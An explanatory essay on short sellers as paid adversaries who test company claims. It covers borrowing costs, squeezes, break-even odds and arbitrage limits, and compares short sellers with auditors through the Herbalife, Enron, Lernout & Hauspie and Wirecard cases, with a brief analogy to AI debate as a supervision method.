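# Short sellers as paid adversaries who test what companies claim

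## Short selling and the people who check company accounts

Short selling is a way to profit from a fall in a share's price. The short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys back the same number to return to the lender, keeping the difference if the price has dropped. Many short sales don't reflect doubts about the company. Market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell a share all day, go short when buy orders exceed sell orders, and options traders do it to offset a risk they hold elsewhere. But some short sellers look for companies whose published accounts are false, because the share price tends to collapse when other investors find out. Unlike almost everyone else who examines a company, they stand to make money if its claims are wrong.

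### How a short sale works

*An Introduction to Short Sales*, a bulletin from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives a simple example. An investor thinks Company A is too expensive at $60 a share, so she borrows shares and immediately sells them at that price. If the price falls to $40, she can buy shares on the open market, return them to the lender and make $20 a share before costs. If the price rises to $80 and she has to buy then, she loses $20 a share.

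With 100 shares, and with the parts that the simple version leaves out, the steps are these:

1. Her broker finds someone who owns the shares and will lend them. The big lenders are custody banks, which look after the holdings of pension funds and index funds and lend on their behalf. Brokers also lend out shares from some of their own customers' accounts.
2. She sells the 100 shares for $6,000. The buyer is an ordinary buyer who has no idea that the shares are on loan.
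3. She posts collateral, so that the lender does not lose out if she fails to return the shares. Under the US rule that Interactive Brokers, a brokerage, explains to its customers, the deposit at the start is 150% of the value of the shares. That means the $6,000 from the sale plus $3,000 of her own.
4. For as long as the loan lasts she pays a borrow fee to the owner of the shares. If the company pays a dividend, she has to pay the owner that too.
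5. She buys 100 shares, returns them and gets her collateral back.

Traders quote the borrow fee as a yearly percentage of the shares' value. Lenders rarely bill for it separately on large loans. Instead, the short seller leaves cash with the lender as collateral, and the lender pays interest on the cash at the market rate minus the fee. D'Avolio (2002), in *The market for borrowing stock*, gives the example of a 5% market rate and a 1.5% fee, which leaves the short seller with 3.5%. When a share is so hard to borrow that the fee exceeds the market rate, the interest rate is negative and the short seller pays the lender.

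Most shares cost very little to borrow. In D'Avolio's data, which cover one large institution's loans in 2000 and 2001, 91% of the stocks on loan cost less than 1% a year. The expensive end of the market has changed a lot since then. In a preliminary paper, *Inefficiencies in the Securities Lending Market*, Daniel, Klos and Rottke (2025) found fees below 1% in 68% of their daily observations of US stocks between January 2024 and June 2025. The highest fee they list was 1,000% a year, or almost 4% a day, for a small drug company on one day in May 2024. That fee is an extreme outlier, but fees in the tens of percent are not. At 50% a year, our investor with her 100 shares would pay roughly $1,500 over six months, and the share price would have to fall by about a quarter before she made anything.

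D'Avolio found that shares with high borrowing fees also tended to show signs of disagreement among investors, such as heavy trading, widely scattered profit forecasts and busy message boards. In the explanation Daniel and colleagues suggest, investors with bad news about a company compete to borrow its shares, which drives up the fee. Institutions that would normally lend the shares take the fee as a warning and sell them instead, often to individuals who do not lend, so the supply of shares to borrow shrinks as demand for them grows.

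The same paper reports that short sellers can pick the right stocks and still make no money. Between 2010 and 2025, the stocks with the highest borrowing fees lagged by about 81% a year after an adjustment for market risk, but borrowing them cost about 85% a year, so short sellers on average made nothing. They did better on stocks with fees between 10% and 50%, where some profit remained after the fee.

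The loan also has no fixed end. The owner can recall the shares on any day, and the short seller must then find another lender or buy the shares at the current price. If she does neither, the lender can use her collateral to buy them. D'Avolio found that recalls were rare, affecting about 2% of the stocks on loan in an average month, and that they did little harm to most short sellers in his sample because prices were falling when they had to buy. But the internet bubble was deflating then, so I would not rely on that result for a rising market.

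### Why the loss has no ceiling

A share price cannot go below zero, so the most our investor can make is the $60 a share that she sold at. Her losses have no such limit. At $180 she has lost $120 a share, twice what she received. Somebody who buys the share at $60 can lose at most $60.

A short position also grows as it loses money. If the price halves to $30, she owes shares worth $3,000, but if it doubles to $120, she owes shares worth $12,000. Her broker will have asked for more collateral well before then, since a price of $90 is enough to use up the whole $9,000 deposit. A shareholder who bought with her own money can wait out a bad year, but a short seller who is right about the company a year too early may run out of money before the price falls.

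In a short squeeze, a price rise or a recall of lent shares forces many short sellers to buy back shares at a loss at the same time. Their buying pushes the price up further, which forces more short sellers to buy, and so on. According to the SEC's *Key Points About Regulation SHO*, a guide to the US short-selling rules, some squeezes occur naturally, but a scheme to manipulate the price or supply of a share to cause one is illegal.

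The car-rental company Avis Budget went through a short squeeze in the spring of 2026. One hedge fund, SRS, owned just under half of the company, and another, Pentwater, had built a 22% stake by the end of March, so few shares were left in circulation. Bloomberg's *Short Sellers Squeezed Hard as Avis Shares Rocket 150%* cites an estimate by the analytics firm S3 Partners that short sellers had at that stage sold about 43% of the tradeable shares. *Meme-Star Avis Budget-Aktie in Turbulenzen* (Stephan, 2026) reports that the share price was under $90 in March, reached a record $847.70 during one Wednesday in April and closed that day at $443.94. S3 put the short sellers' losses at $5 billion, according to Exame's *Locadora de carros dispara 700% na bolsa* (2026). The stock analysts Stephan cites thought the share was worth $116.60 on average. By that measure a short sale at $200 was a sound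 bet, but at the peak it showed a loss of nearly $650 a share.

It can be hard to tell afterwards how much of a price rise was due to a short squeeze. The best-known possible example is GameStop, a video-game retailer whose shares shot up in January 2021 while many small investors were buying them. The SEC's staff concluded that enthusiasm among buyers, not short sellers buying back shares, had sustained the rise. Joshua Mitts of Columbia Law School and his co-authors dispute this in *An Academic Critique of the SEC’s GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). I think their best point is that the staff's trading data began on 24 December 2020, so the calculation left out any short position opened before then. They believe that short sellers buying back shares made up a nontrivial part of the trading, but concede that they cannot say how large a part without the SEC's confidential data.

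### What a company publishes, and who checks it

A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange has to publish accounts. The main document is the annual report, and US companies also report every quarter. The first figures to check for fraud are revenue (the value of what the company sold in the period), profit (what remains of revenue after costs) and cash (the money it has in the bank).

A company's profit and the cash it takes in can differ for innocent reasons. Suppose it delivers $10 million of goods in December and the customer pays in March. The revenue and profit from the sale count in the old year, but the cash arrives in the new one. Until then, the accounts show a $10 million unpaid bill. A fraudster can exploit the same gap, because an invented sale adds to revenue and profit straight away, and the unpaid bill it creates looks like any other for a while. This is why people who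 distrust a company's accounts often begin by comparing its profit with its cash, though this doesn't help if the company has made up the bank balance as well.

When a company's published accounts turn out to be wrong, it issues a restatement, which formally corrects them. Many restatements fix honest mistakes, but a large one is still about as close as investors get to an official admission that they bought shares on false numbers.

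Investors usually cannot visit a company's warehouse or call its bank, so they depend on others to check its claims. The auditor has the formal role. It is an accounting firm that the company hires and pays to examine its accounts every year and give an opinion on them. Auditing is cooperative in that the auditor works with records and access the company supplies. That access is valuable, and no other outsider routinely has it, but this arrangement also means that the company chooses, or at least handles, much of what the auditor sees.

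Regulators such as the SEC in the United States and BaFin in Germany can demand documents and impose penalties. They oversee thousands of companies but can look closely at only a few at a time, so what prompts them to look matters a lot.

Stock analysts, who mostly work for banks and brokers, forecast profits and recommend shares to buy or sell. They are the people an ordinary investor is most likely to hear from, but they generally start from the published accounts. They may also miss warnings that are already available. Daniel and colleagues found that the fees for borrowing shares before a forecast helped to predict how wrong the forecast would be, so analysts were not fully using information from the lending market.

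Journalists cannot compel anyone to give them information. They can talk to former employees and customers, compare what they hear with the accounts, and publish their suspicions to a large audience. Newspapers generally do not let reporters trade the shares they write about.

Short sellers have no right of access to a company's records either, and they work from much the same sources as journalists, such as public filings, customers, former employees and occasional visits to company addresses, some of which turn out to be empty offices. Many never comment publicly, so other investors see only the short interest, the total number of open short positions in the share, which US exchanges publish at regular intervals. Short interest is an imprecise signal because it counts people who suspect fraud together with people who are hedging.

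An activist short seller, by contrast, bets against a company's shares and then publishes a report arguing the case against it. Readers know that the author wants the price to fall and makes money if they believe the report. The author has spent months on the company and usually includes documents and photographs. The argument may still be false, though a short seller who has to wait for the company to collapse will also care whether it is true.

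### Three companies

Short sellers bet against each company in this table before it failed. Enron was an American energy company, Lernout & Hauspie a Belgian maker of speech-recognition software, and Wirecard a German firm that processed card payments.

| Company | What it claimed | When short sellers first acted | When it collapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enron | Large, fast-growing profits from trading energy | November 2000 | December 2001 |
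| Lernout & Hauspie | Soaring sales in South Korea | By August 2000 | November 2000 |
| Wirecard | Fast-growing profits, and €1.9 billion in cash in Asia | 2008 | June 2020 |

The last column gives the month in which the company filed for bankruptcy or insolvency. The date for the short sellers of Lernout & Hauspie is the latest they could have started, because the hedge fund Rocker Partners was already short when The Register's *L&H goes on Korean offensive against WSJ* (2000) covered the dispute over the Korean sales that August.

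All of these claims were public, but hardly any of the people who relied on them could test them. They were in the position of a judge, someone who must decide between a claim and its critic without being able to check everything. Regulators and courts are often in that position, as is the human or weaker model in AI debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides. The cooperative auditor gives the judge an opinion that the company has paid for. A short seller is a paid adversary, a checker who earns money when a claim turns out to be false or when people come to believe that it is. What does a judge who cannot check a claim gain from someone who gets paid if the claim fails?

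## Why a short seller is paid to find false claims

A short seller who suspects a company has to spend money before she can make any. She pays for the research, she pays the borrow fee for as long as the bet is open, and she may lose on the shares themselves. The bet is worth making if

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss − borrow fees − research cost > 0

where p is the chance that the price falls in time, meaning before she has to give up and buy the shares back.

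### What the odds have to be

Suppose she shorts 10,000 shares at $100, a million dollars in all. She expects the price to drop to $20 if other investors come round to her view, which would earn her $800,000. If it climbs to $140 instead, she will buy back and lose $400,000. The borrow fee is 5% a year of the starting value, or $50,000, and the research cost her $100,000. If the price reaches one of those two levels after a year, she breaks even when

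p × 800,000 − (1 − p) × 400,000 − 50,000 − 100,000 = 0

This gives p = 550,000 / 1,200,000, or about 46%. If she has to wait three years, the fees come to $150,000 and the break-even p rises to about 54%. (The sum leaves out dividends and the interest on her collateral.)

Somebody who knows nothing special about the company would do worse than that. If the current price is fair, so that rises and falls cancel out on average, the chance of the shares reaching $20 before $140 is one in three. At those odds the expected gain on the shares equals the expected loss, so on average the short seller loses the fee and the cost of her research. In the one-year case, her research therefore has to raise her chances from 33% to 46% just to break even.

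The break-even point moves a lot when the terms of the bet change:

| What changes in the one-year example | Break-even p |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46% |
| The borrow fee is 50% a year | 83% |
| She also paid for four investigations that found nothing | 79% |
| She shorts $5 million of shares instead of $1 million | 39% |
| She shorts $100,000 of shares | None: she loses money even if p is 100% |

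The dead ends matter because a short seller does not know in advance which companies are lying, so her profit on the one she bets against has to cover the cost of researching all the others. The last two rows show the effect of research costs being roughly the same however large the bet is. A short seller with little money can be certain of a fraud and still have no reason to spend $100,000 proving it.

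### A false claim is not enough

It is easy to misread p as the chance that the company's claim is false. What she needs is for the market to be convinced, and to be convinced in time. Write q for the chance that the claim is false, r for the chance that the price falls in time if it is false, and s for the chance that the price falls in time even though the claim is true. Then

p = q × r + (1 − q) × s

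A short seller might be 90% sure that a company is a fraud. Because the alleged fraud is hard to explain, she puts her chance of convincing other investors within the year at 45%. If the company is honest, she thinks there is a 30% chance that its shares would fall as far for some other reason. Her p is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 44%, which is just below break-even, so she should not short the company.

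Suppose a company is probably honest, with only a 30% chance (q) that its claim is false, but someone could write an alarming report about it. If a bet against the company succeeds 80% of the time when the claim is false (r) and 40% of the time when it is true (s), its overall chance of success (p) is 52%. The bet then makes money on average, which is why some people can profit from false reports.

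Short sellers have most reason to look for falsehoods that an outsider can grasp quickly, such as an office that turns out to be empty or a customer who denies signing a contract. They have less reason to pursue a fraud that only a specialist in, say, insurance reserves could follow, even if it is bigger.

### Why the price isn't already right

Exposing a false claim can still be worth $800,000 when our short seller starts, because share prices can't reflect everything that research could find if research costs money. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why. If prices did reflect all of it, anyone could rely on the price instead of doing research, so nobody would pay for research. Prices would then reflect no research at all, and one person who did pay for some could beat everybody else, so that situation couldn't last either.

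Their way out is to add noise. Traders in their model choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return is something that a trader can learn in advance by paying a cost, c, and the rest is something that nobody can learn. Traders who don't pay watch the price and try to work out from it what the others know. They can only do this roughly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a low price may mean bad news or just a lot of sellers. More and more traders pay for the information until the advantage from having it only just covers the cost. At that point the share of the knowable variation that the price fails to reflect is

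1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and the knowable part of the return, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the knowable part divided by the variance of the unknowable part. If a × c is 0.05 and n is 1, the price leaves out about 11% of what research could reveal. If the research cost c doubles, it leaves out about 22%.

The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise makes the price harder to read, but it also makes private information more valuable, so more traders buy it, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

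Grossman and Stiglitz could prove this only for a particular example, in which returns are normally distributed and traders' dislike of risk does not depend on their wealth. Their informed traders also never lie or misread the evidence. But the basic argument is hard to dispute. If checking a claim is expensive and nobody earns anything by it, nobody will check. This applies to good news as well as bad, but bad news is usually more expensive to act on. Anyone with cash can buy a share that looks cheap, while someone who doesn't already own an overpriced share has to borrow it before selling it. False good news therefore probably survives longer than false bad news.

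### How a correct bet runs out of money

In the example, the short seller gave up at $140. If she was right about the company, that was a bad moment to stop, since the price now had $120 to fall instead of $80. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, show how this can happen even to a trader who cannot be wrong. (Arbitrage, in the strict sense, is buying something in one market and selling the same thing for more in another. Economists also use the word more loosely for any bet that a wrong price will correct itself.)

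"The Limits of Arbitrage" gives the example of two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds on a fixed date, one trading at DM240,000 in London and the other at DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down deposits of DM6,500. The two prices must meet by the delivery date, so he is sure to make DM5,000 if he can hold both contracts until then. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000 while the London price stays the same, the Frankfurt exchange immediately demands another DM5,000, and he has to close the trade at a loss if he can't pay. A short seller is in a weaker position than this trader because she may be mistaken and there is no date by which the share price has to be right.

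Most professional traders also bet with other people's money, and Shleifer and Vishny think that this makes the problem a good deal worse. The clients of a fund don't understand its trades well enough to judge them, so they judge the fund by its results. In their model a fund that starts with one dollar has

a × x + 1 − a

dollars to work with in the next period, where x is what its trades have turned each dollar into, and a (not the a of the previous formula) is how strongly clients react. If the fund loses 20%, x is 0.8. When a is 1, the fund simply has 80 cents left. When a is 2, it has 60 cents, because clients have taken out another 20.

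The clients are being reasonable, because they can't tell a good trader with bad luck from a bad trader, and a loss is some evidence that the trader is bad. But they withdraw their money just when the mispricing is largest and the trade is most attractive. Traders who foresee this bet less in the first place. A short seller also worries that lenders may recall her shares, and a squeeze like the one on the short sellers of Lernout & Hauspie can force her out of a bet she would have won.

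### Why small short sellers publish

Our short seller can do little about the borrow fee or her clients' patience, but by publishing what she found she can raise r, the chance that other investors come to agree with her.

Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied 124 such campaigns in the United States from 2006 to 2011. The short sellers were small investors who faced obstacles to short selling and the risk that uninformed buyers would push the price up further. They published their information to persuade the company's own shareholders to sell. Shareholders can sell without borrowing shares, and together they own far more than a small short seller could borrow.

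In response, views of the target companies' SEC filings, trading volume and volatility all jumped, and existing shareholders sold. The companies lost a combined $14.8 billion in market value, or about $119 million per campaign. Ljungqvist and Qian conclude that even extreme constraints on short selling do not necessarily stop such traders from correcting a price. The jump in filing views is encouraging because it suggests that at least some readers checked the accusations against the companies' documents. The fall in share prices is weaker evidence of correction, because a persuasive false report would also cause one.

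Publishing a report can turn a losing trade into a profitable one. Without publishing, the short seller who is 90% sure of a fraud and has a p of 44% would lose about $28,000 on average. If a good report raises her chance of convincing the market from 45% to 70% and the price moves within three months, p rises to 66%, the borrow fee falls to $12,500, and she can expect to make about $280,000. Nearly all of the improvement comes from persuading the market, not from the lower fee.

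She gives her research away, and other traders learn from her report that there are short sellers to squeeze. *How Can Bad News Increase Price* examines these short squeezes, in which the price goes up after a short report is published.

Lack of money cannot be the whole reason for publishing, because large hedge funds do it too. *Short campaigns by hedge funds* (2026) gives the example of Lakewood Capital, which announced at an investment conference in 2015 that it was short Universal Insurance Holdings and alleged, among other things, that the insurer's reserves were too small. The shares fell by nearly 30% the next day. A fund with plenty of capital can wait longer than an individual, but it still gains from a higher p, and gains more with a bigger position.

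### Ackman and Herbalife

Herbalife sells weight-loss shakes and vitamins through distributors, who can earn money both by selling the products and by recruiting other distributors. In December 2012 Bill Ackman, who runs the hedge fund Pershing Square, launched a public campaign against the company, backed by a $1 billion short position, according to Direct Selling News' *Hedge Fund Manager Ackman Exits Losing Bet Against Herbalife* (2018). He was betting that the shares would go to zero. He repeatedly called Herbalife an illegal pyramid scheme and vowed to destroy it, according to Fortune's *Bill Ackman Is Said to Cede Herbalife Fight, Ending 5-Year Saga* (2018). In a pyramid scheme, participants earn money mainly by recruiting others rather than by selling to real customers, so most of them must lose money.

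Ackman was rich and famous, and he published his case, so he should have been able to raise p if anyone could. But not all shareholders did what he wanted. Carl Icahn, another well-known investor, became Herbalife's largest shareholder during the campaign (Fortune, 2018). Ackman also had a chance to convince the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC opened an investigation in March 2014, a year after the National Consumers League, a campaign group, asked for one (National Consumers League, 2016). Ackman's campaign came before both the request and the investigation, but this doesn't prove that he caused either.

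On 15 July 2016, Herbalife settled FTC charges that it had deceived people about what they could earn and had rewarded them for recruiting buyers, whether or not any customer wanted the product. The FTC's chair, Edith Ramirez, said at the *Herbalife Press Conference* (2016) that more than half of the distributors Herbalife called sales leaders had received less than $300 in 2014 as rewards for recruiting. Herbalife agreed to pay $200 million in refunds to distributors and to rebuild its pay system so that their rewards depended on sales it could verify. Those rewards would shrink if less than 80% of its net sales went to real users. The FTC (2016) also required Herbalife to hire an independent compliance auditor for seven years.

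All of this is close to what Ackman had said, but the FTC did not charge Herbalife with being a pyramid scheme. Reporters repeatedly asked Ramirez about this, and she said the agency cared more about the facts and quick relief for consumers than about the label. She also rejected Herbalife's claim that the FTC had cleared it. "They were not determined not to have been a pyramid," she said. Because the FTC settled, its case ended without a ruling on the question.

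ABC13's *Herbalife to pay $200M, but avoids more serious charges* (2016) reports that the shares surged before the market opened that morning, so shareholders seem to have been relieved. Ackman needed the FTC to shut the company down, or at least to frighten its owners into selling, and a fine and a seven-year auditor did neither. His claim may well have been mostly right, but p still turned out to be low.

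By November 2017, Herbalife's shares had risen roughly 50% that year. Fortune's *Bill Ackman Is Capping His Losses on Herbalife* (2017) reports that Ackman bought back the borrowed shares and replaced them with put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. If the share price rises, the owner loses only what he paid for the option, but he has to be right before it expires. Ackman told Reuters that his potential loss was now capped at 3% of the firm's capital. Pershing Square Holdings (2017), one of his funds, told shareholders in a letter that month that Herbalife had reduced its return by 4.6 percentage points in the first ten months of the year.

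Ackman gave up the options as well in February 2018, when the shares stood 95% above their price at the start of his campaign. A $1 billion short position held unchanged over that period would have lost about $950 million before fees. He changed his position along the way, so this figure indicates only the rough scale of his loss.

Pershing Square Holdings' *2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists Herbalife as the fund's worst investment of the year, in which the fund lost 4.0% after fees while the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 21.8%. Unlike the clients in Shleifer and Vishny's model, the fund's investors could not withdraw their money. They could only sell their shares to somebody else, and the shares traded well below the value of what the fund owned. When the fund bought some back, it paid about 20% less than that value on average. Its chairman, Anne Farlow, wrote that the persistent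 discount showed that some investors had lost confidence in the manager, and she counted the exit from Herbalife among the steps he had taken to limit losses. Herbalife was only one of several bad investments, but the pressure on Ackman to close a losing bet was much as Shleifer and Vishny would have predicted, even though investors could not withdraw their money.

Six years later, in February 2024, Herbalife's shares fell 32% in a day to their lowest price in 14 years. Ackman no longer had any money on the stock, but he called it a very good day for his "psychological short" (Reinicke and Mulima, 2024, *Bill Ackman claims delayed victory over Herbalife after stock's 32% plunge*). The shares were now below their price when he went public with his short in 2012. But this doesn't show that he was right about the pyramid scheme, since a company can decline for many reasons in eleven years.

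### Companies that nobody bets against

Ackman could at least place his bet, because the company was listed. An unlisted company has no publicly traded shares to borrow and sell, so a short seller who discovers that its accounts are false usually cannot profit from it. She can sometimes bet against a listed company that owns a stake in it or depends on it for business, but the link is seldom strong enough to make this profitable.

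A short seller can bet only a small amount against a company whose shares are thinly traded, because her selling pushes the price down before she has built a position and her buying pushes it up when she closes it. With the example's prices, costs and one-year wait, a short seller with a p of 60% needs a position of about $370,000 to break even. If she can short 1% of a company's tradeable shares without moving the price, all its tradeable shares together must be worth at least $37 million.

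A short seller cannot borrow some companies' shares, perhaps because the founding family holds most of them and doesn't lend, and she can borrow others only at a very high fee. At 50% a year, she needs to be 83% sure of winning within twelve months, and if she has to wait two years, no probability of winning is high enough. Publishing a report doesn't solve this, because she earns nothing from it unless she has a position that profits. She can buy put options on some companies instead, but the dealers who sell them generally protect themselves by shorting the shares and include the borrowing cost in the price.

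Large, heavily traded companies are also safe from short sellers if their falsehoods are small enough. If false accounts inflate a company's share price by 5%, a million-dollar short position gains about $50,000 when the truth comes out, which is half what the research alone cost.

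## How an auditor's job differs from a short seller's

Companies listed on an exchange need an audit every year, even if no short seller examines them. An audit firm can turn down a client, but the company must then find another firm to sign its audit report. Readers of the accounts therefore always have an auditor's opinion to rely on, though it provides less assurance than many of them assume.

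### What an audit promises

An auditor gives reasonable assurance, meaning a high level of confidence but not certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it would probably change a sensible investor's decisions. There is no fixed threshold, though auditors often start from about 5% of profit before tax. At a company that earns $200 million before tax, an invented sale of $3 million would fall well below that. It might still be material if, for example, it turned a missed profit target into a met one.

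Auditors don't check every transaction either. They usually look at the largest ones and test a sample of the rest. Suppose that a fraction f of a company's invoices are fake, that the auditor tests k of them at random, and that each test has a chance d of exposing a fake. The chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − f × d)^k

If 5% of the invoices are fake and the test detects every fake it is applied to (d is 1), a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are fake, the chance falls to 45%, and the auditor needs a sample of about 300 to bring it back to 95%. But a company that plans its fraud around the audit can also lower d. If nine in ten fakes pass the test, the sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of catching one. If they all pass, the auditor would find none even by testing every invoice.

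The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the international rules on fraud for auditors, and more than 130 jurisdictions use its standards. According to its fact sheet on the revised version, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), a company's managers and directors have the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. The auditor must plan and carry out the audit to get reasonable assurance that fraud has not made the accounts materially wrong. An auditor who misses a fraud has therefore not necessarily broken any rule.

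The revised standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For companies that report by calendar year, it first covers the 2027 accounts, which will come out in early 2028. Under the older version, auditors may accept records as genuine unless they have a reason to doubt them. According to Ciferi's *ISA 240 (Revised 2024)*, a guide from a supplier of audit templates, the revision drops that principle. The IAASB itself mentions only the removal of language that could undermine scepticism.

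The new rules also require auditors to find out about the company's whistleblower programme and, before they finish, to consider whether they have enough evidence about fraud. Their tests must not be biased towards either confirming or contradicting what management says, whereas a short seller looks mainly for contradictions.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse, sets the standards for audits of listed companies. These standards require auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether caused by error or fraud. US law also requires an auditor who finds a probable illegal act to tell the company. If the act is material and the company does nothing, the auditor must report to the board of directors, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If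 the board fails to do so, the auditor must report directly to the SEC within another day.

### Who pays and who takes the risk

An auditor and an activist short seller may read the same accounts but have quite different things to gain and lose. Whistleblowers and journalists also expose false accounts, but they don't profit from a falling share price.

| | Auditor | Activist short seller | Whistleblower | Journalist |
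| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | The company under audit | Other traders, if the price falls | Usually nobody, though the SEC pays some US whistleblowers | A news organisation |
| Who chooses the target? | The company chooses the auditor | The short seller | Nobody: it is usually her employer | The reporter and editor |
| What evidence can they see? | Ledgers, contracts, bank letters and staff, largely through the company | Public filings, customers, former employees and premises seen from outside | Whatever her job lets her see | Much the same as the short seller, plus leaks |
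| What does missing a fraud cost? | Possible lawsuits and penalties, often years later | Nothing | Nothing | A story |
| What does a false accusation cost? | Probably the client | Money, if nobody believes it, and perhaps a lawsuit | Often her job | Reputation, and perhaps a libel suit |
| What must they publish? | An opinion every year | In the EU, a net short position of 0.5% or more of the shares | Nothing | Nothing |

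A net short position is the amount by which an investor's bets on a fall in a share exceed their bets on a rise.

An auditor who suspects fraud loses income by walking away from the client. Suppose an audit firm makes $2 million a year from a client it expects to keep for ten years. If it refuses to sign the accounts, it will lose the client and $20 million. If it signs and a fraud later comes to light, lawsuits and lost business will cost it $200 million. On money alone, it should refuse only if the chance of a fraud that later comes to light is above 10%. These figures are invented, and most auditors have other reasons to be honest, but an individual partner may have a stronger financial incentive to sign than the firm does, because one big client can make up most of her work. A short seller with the same suspicion loses nothing by walking away, but she loses money on every accusation that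 fails.

A US whistleblower can also earn a lot by exposing a fraud, because the SEC pays 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. But she earns nothing unless the case succeeds, so unlike a short seller, she can't profit from a false accusation just because people believe it.

An auditor has better evidence than a short seller but publishes less of it. An audit opinion is a few pages of mostly standard wording, and the working papers behind it stay private, though a bankruptcy may open them. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Auskunfts- und Einsichtsrechte des Insolvenzverwalters gegenüber Wirtschaftsprüfern* (2025), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, deals with an insolvency administrator's right to see an auditor's files. A short seller's report rests on weaker sources, but readers can examine its photographs and documents and judge the claims themselves.

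### Arthur Andersen at Enron

Arthur Andersen audited Enron and also sold it tax and consulting work. In 2000 Enron paid the firm $25 million for the audit and $27 million for everything else. These fees were a small part of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered a great deal to the Houston office that handled Enron.

Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that did business with Enron. Some of these deals involved a group of entities called the Raptors, which promised to cover Enron's losses if certain of its investments fell in value. When they did fall, Enron recorded a gain on the promise, which cancelled out the loss. But the Raptors could pay only with Enron shares that Enron had put in, so Enron was insuring itself. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's February 2002 hearing, *Lessons Learned from Enron's Collapse* (2002), the committee's chairman,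 Billy Tauzin, said such deals had inflated Enron's profits by more than $1 billion over three years.

Tauzin also said that Andersen "knew or should have discovered" that the Fastow deals were fraudulent. He was a politician making an opening statement two months after the bankruptcy, but Andersen certainly knew about the partnerships. An inquiry by Enron's own board, led by the law professor William Powers, found that Andersen had billed Enron $5.7 million, on top of its audit fees, for advice on Fastow's partnerships and a related one called Chewco. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email that congressional investigators later released, they talked about Fastow's conflict of interest and fees that might reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept Enron as a client, and a few weeks later, after Enron complained,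 it removed Carl Bass, an in-house expert who had objected to the accounting for the Raptors, from Enron work.

So Andersen's problem was not mainly a lack of evidence. John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the House committee, blamed the pressure on honest auditors to win other business from their clients and to come up with acceptable answers. Andersen did eventually suffer for its mistake. Its staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its employees.

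### KPMG at Lernout & Hauspie

Auditors often test sales by asking customers to confirm what they bought and what they still owe, which depends on the customers being real. The Journal of Accountancy's *Fraud* (2001) reports that Lernout & Hauspie admitted its Korean division had faked $100 million of revenue and had staff pose as customers to deceive the KPMG auditors. In the sampling formula, d was close to zero for those sales, so a larger sample would not have helped much.

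The Korean unit also sold unpaid customer bills to local banks for real cash. Under side agreements that the auditors did not see, the unit had to repay the banks if the customers never paid. An auditor who compared the unit's profit with its cash, normally a good check, would have found the cash in its accounts.

This version of events suited both Lernout & Hauspie, which could blame a distant subsidiary, and KPMG, which could say that criminals had fooled it. KPMG nonetheless agreed in 2004 to pay $115 million to settle investors' claims. Outsiders had raised doubts about the Korean sales without access to the company's ledgers.

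### EY at Wirecard

Wirecard falsely claimed to hold €1.9 billion in Asian bank accounts managed by a trustee. An auditor can test such a claim by writing to the bank, provided the letter reaches the bank and not an accomplice. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for three years not checked with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

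By the time of the 2019 audit, the money was supposedly in the Philippines. Two banks there said that the documents listing Wirecard's balances were fake, and EY refused to sign the accounts. It had approved Wirecard's accounts for every year from 2014 to 2018.

In April 2023, Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies, banks and other companies of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The ban probably hurt EY more than the fines, although the firm could keep its existing clients.

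Investors want far more than that. tagesschau's *Dämpfer für Zehntausende Wirecard-Kläger* reported in February 2025 that about 8,700 of them were suing, another 19,000 had registered claims, and the total could reach €8.5 billion. Wirecard cannot pay. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell puts its remaining assets at about €650 million, and the Bundesgerichtshof has ruled that ordinary creditors come before shareholders. EY is the obvious target because it is solvent.

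The investors wanted to bring EY into a model case, a German procedure that settles questions common to many lawsuits at once. The Bavarian Supreme Regional Court refused in February 2025. A model case could include only claims about false information given to the market, and the court held that Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts, including EY's opinion. The Bundesgerichtshof agreed in an order that Gesetze Bayern (2025), the state's legal database, dates to 26 March 2026. The press did not cover the order until October, when dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* reported that the court had rejected every appeal.

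Neither court decided whether EY had done anything wrong, and investors can still sue it separately. Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach, lawyers for the lead claimant, welcome the order in their press release *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026) because suspended lawsuits can now resume. Investors who had only registered a claim have three months to file a lawsuit. The lawyers expect to conclude all the cases successfully in 2027, though claimants' lawyers tend to be optimistic. The main obstacle, which they also mention, is that the Bundesgerichtshof considers EY liable only if it caused harm intentionally and in a way that offends public policy. If so, carelessness alone would not be enough, however bad the audit was. Radomsky concludes in *Dämpfer für Wirecard-Aktionäre* that the shareholders' hopes have clearly shrunk.

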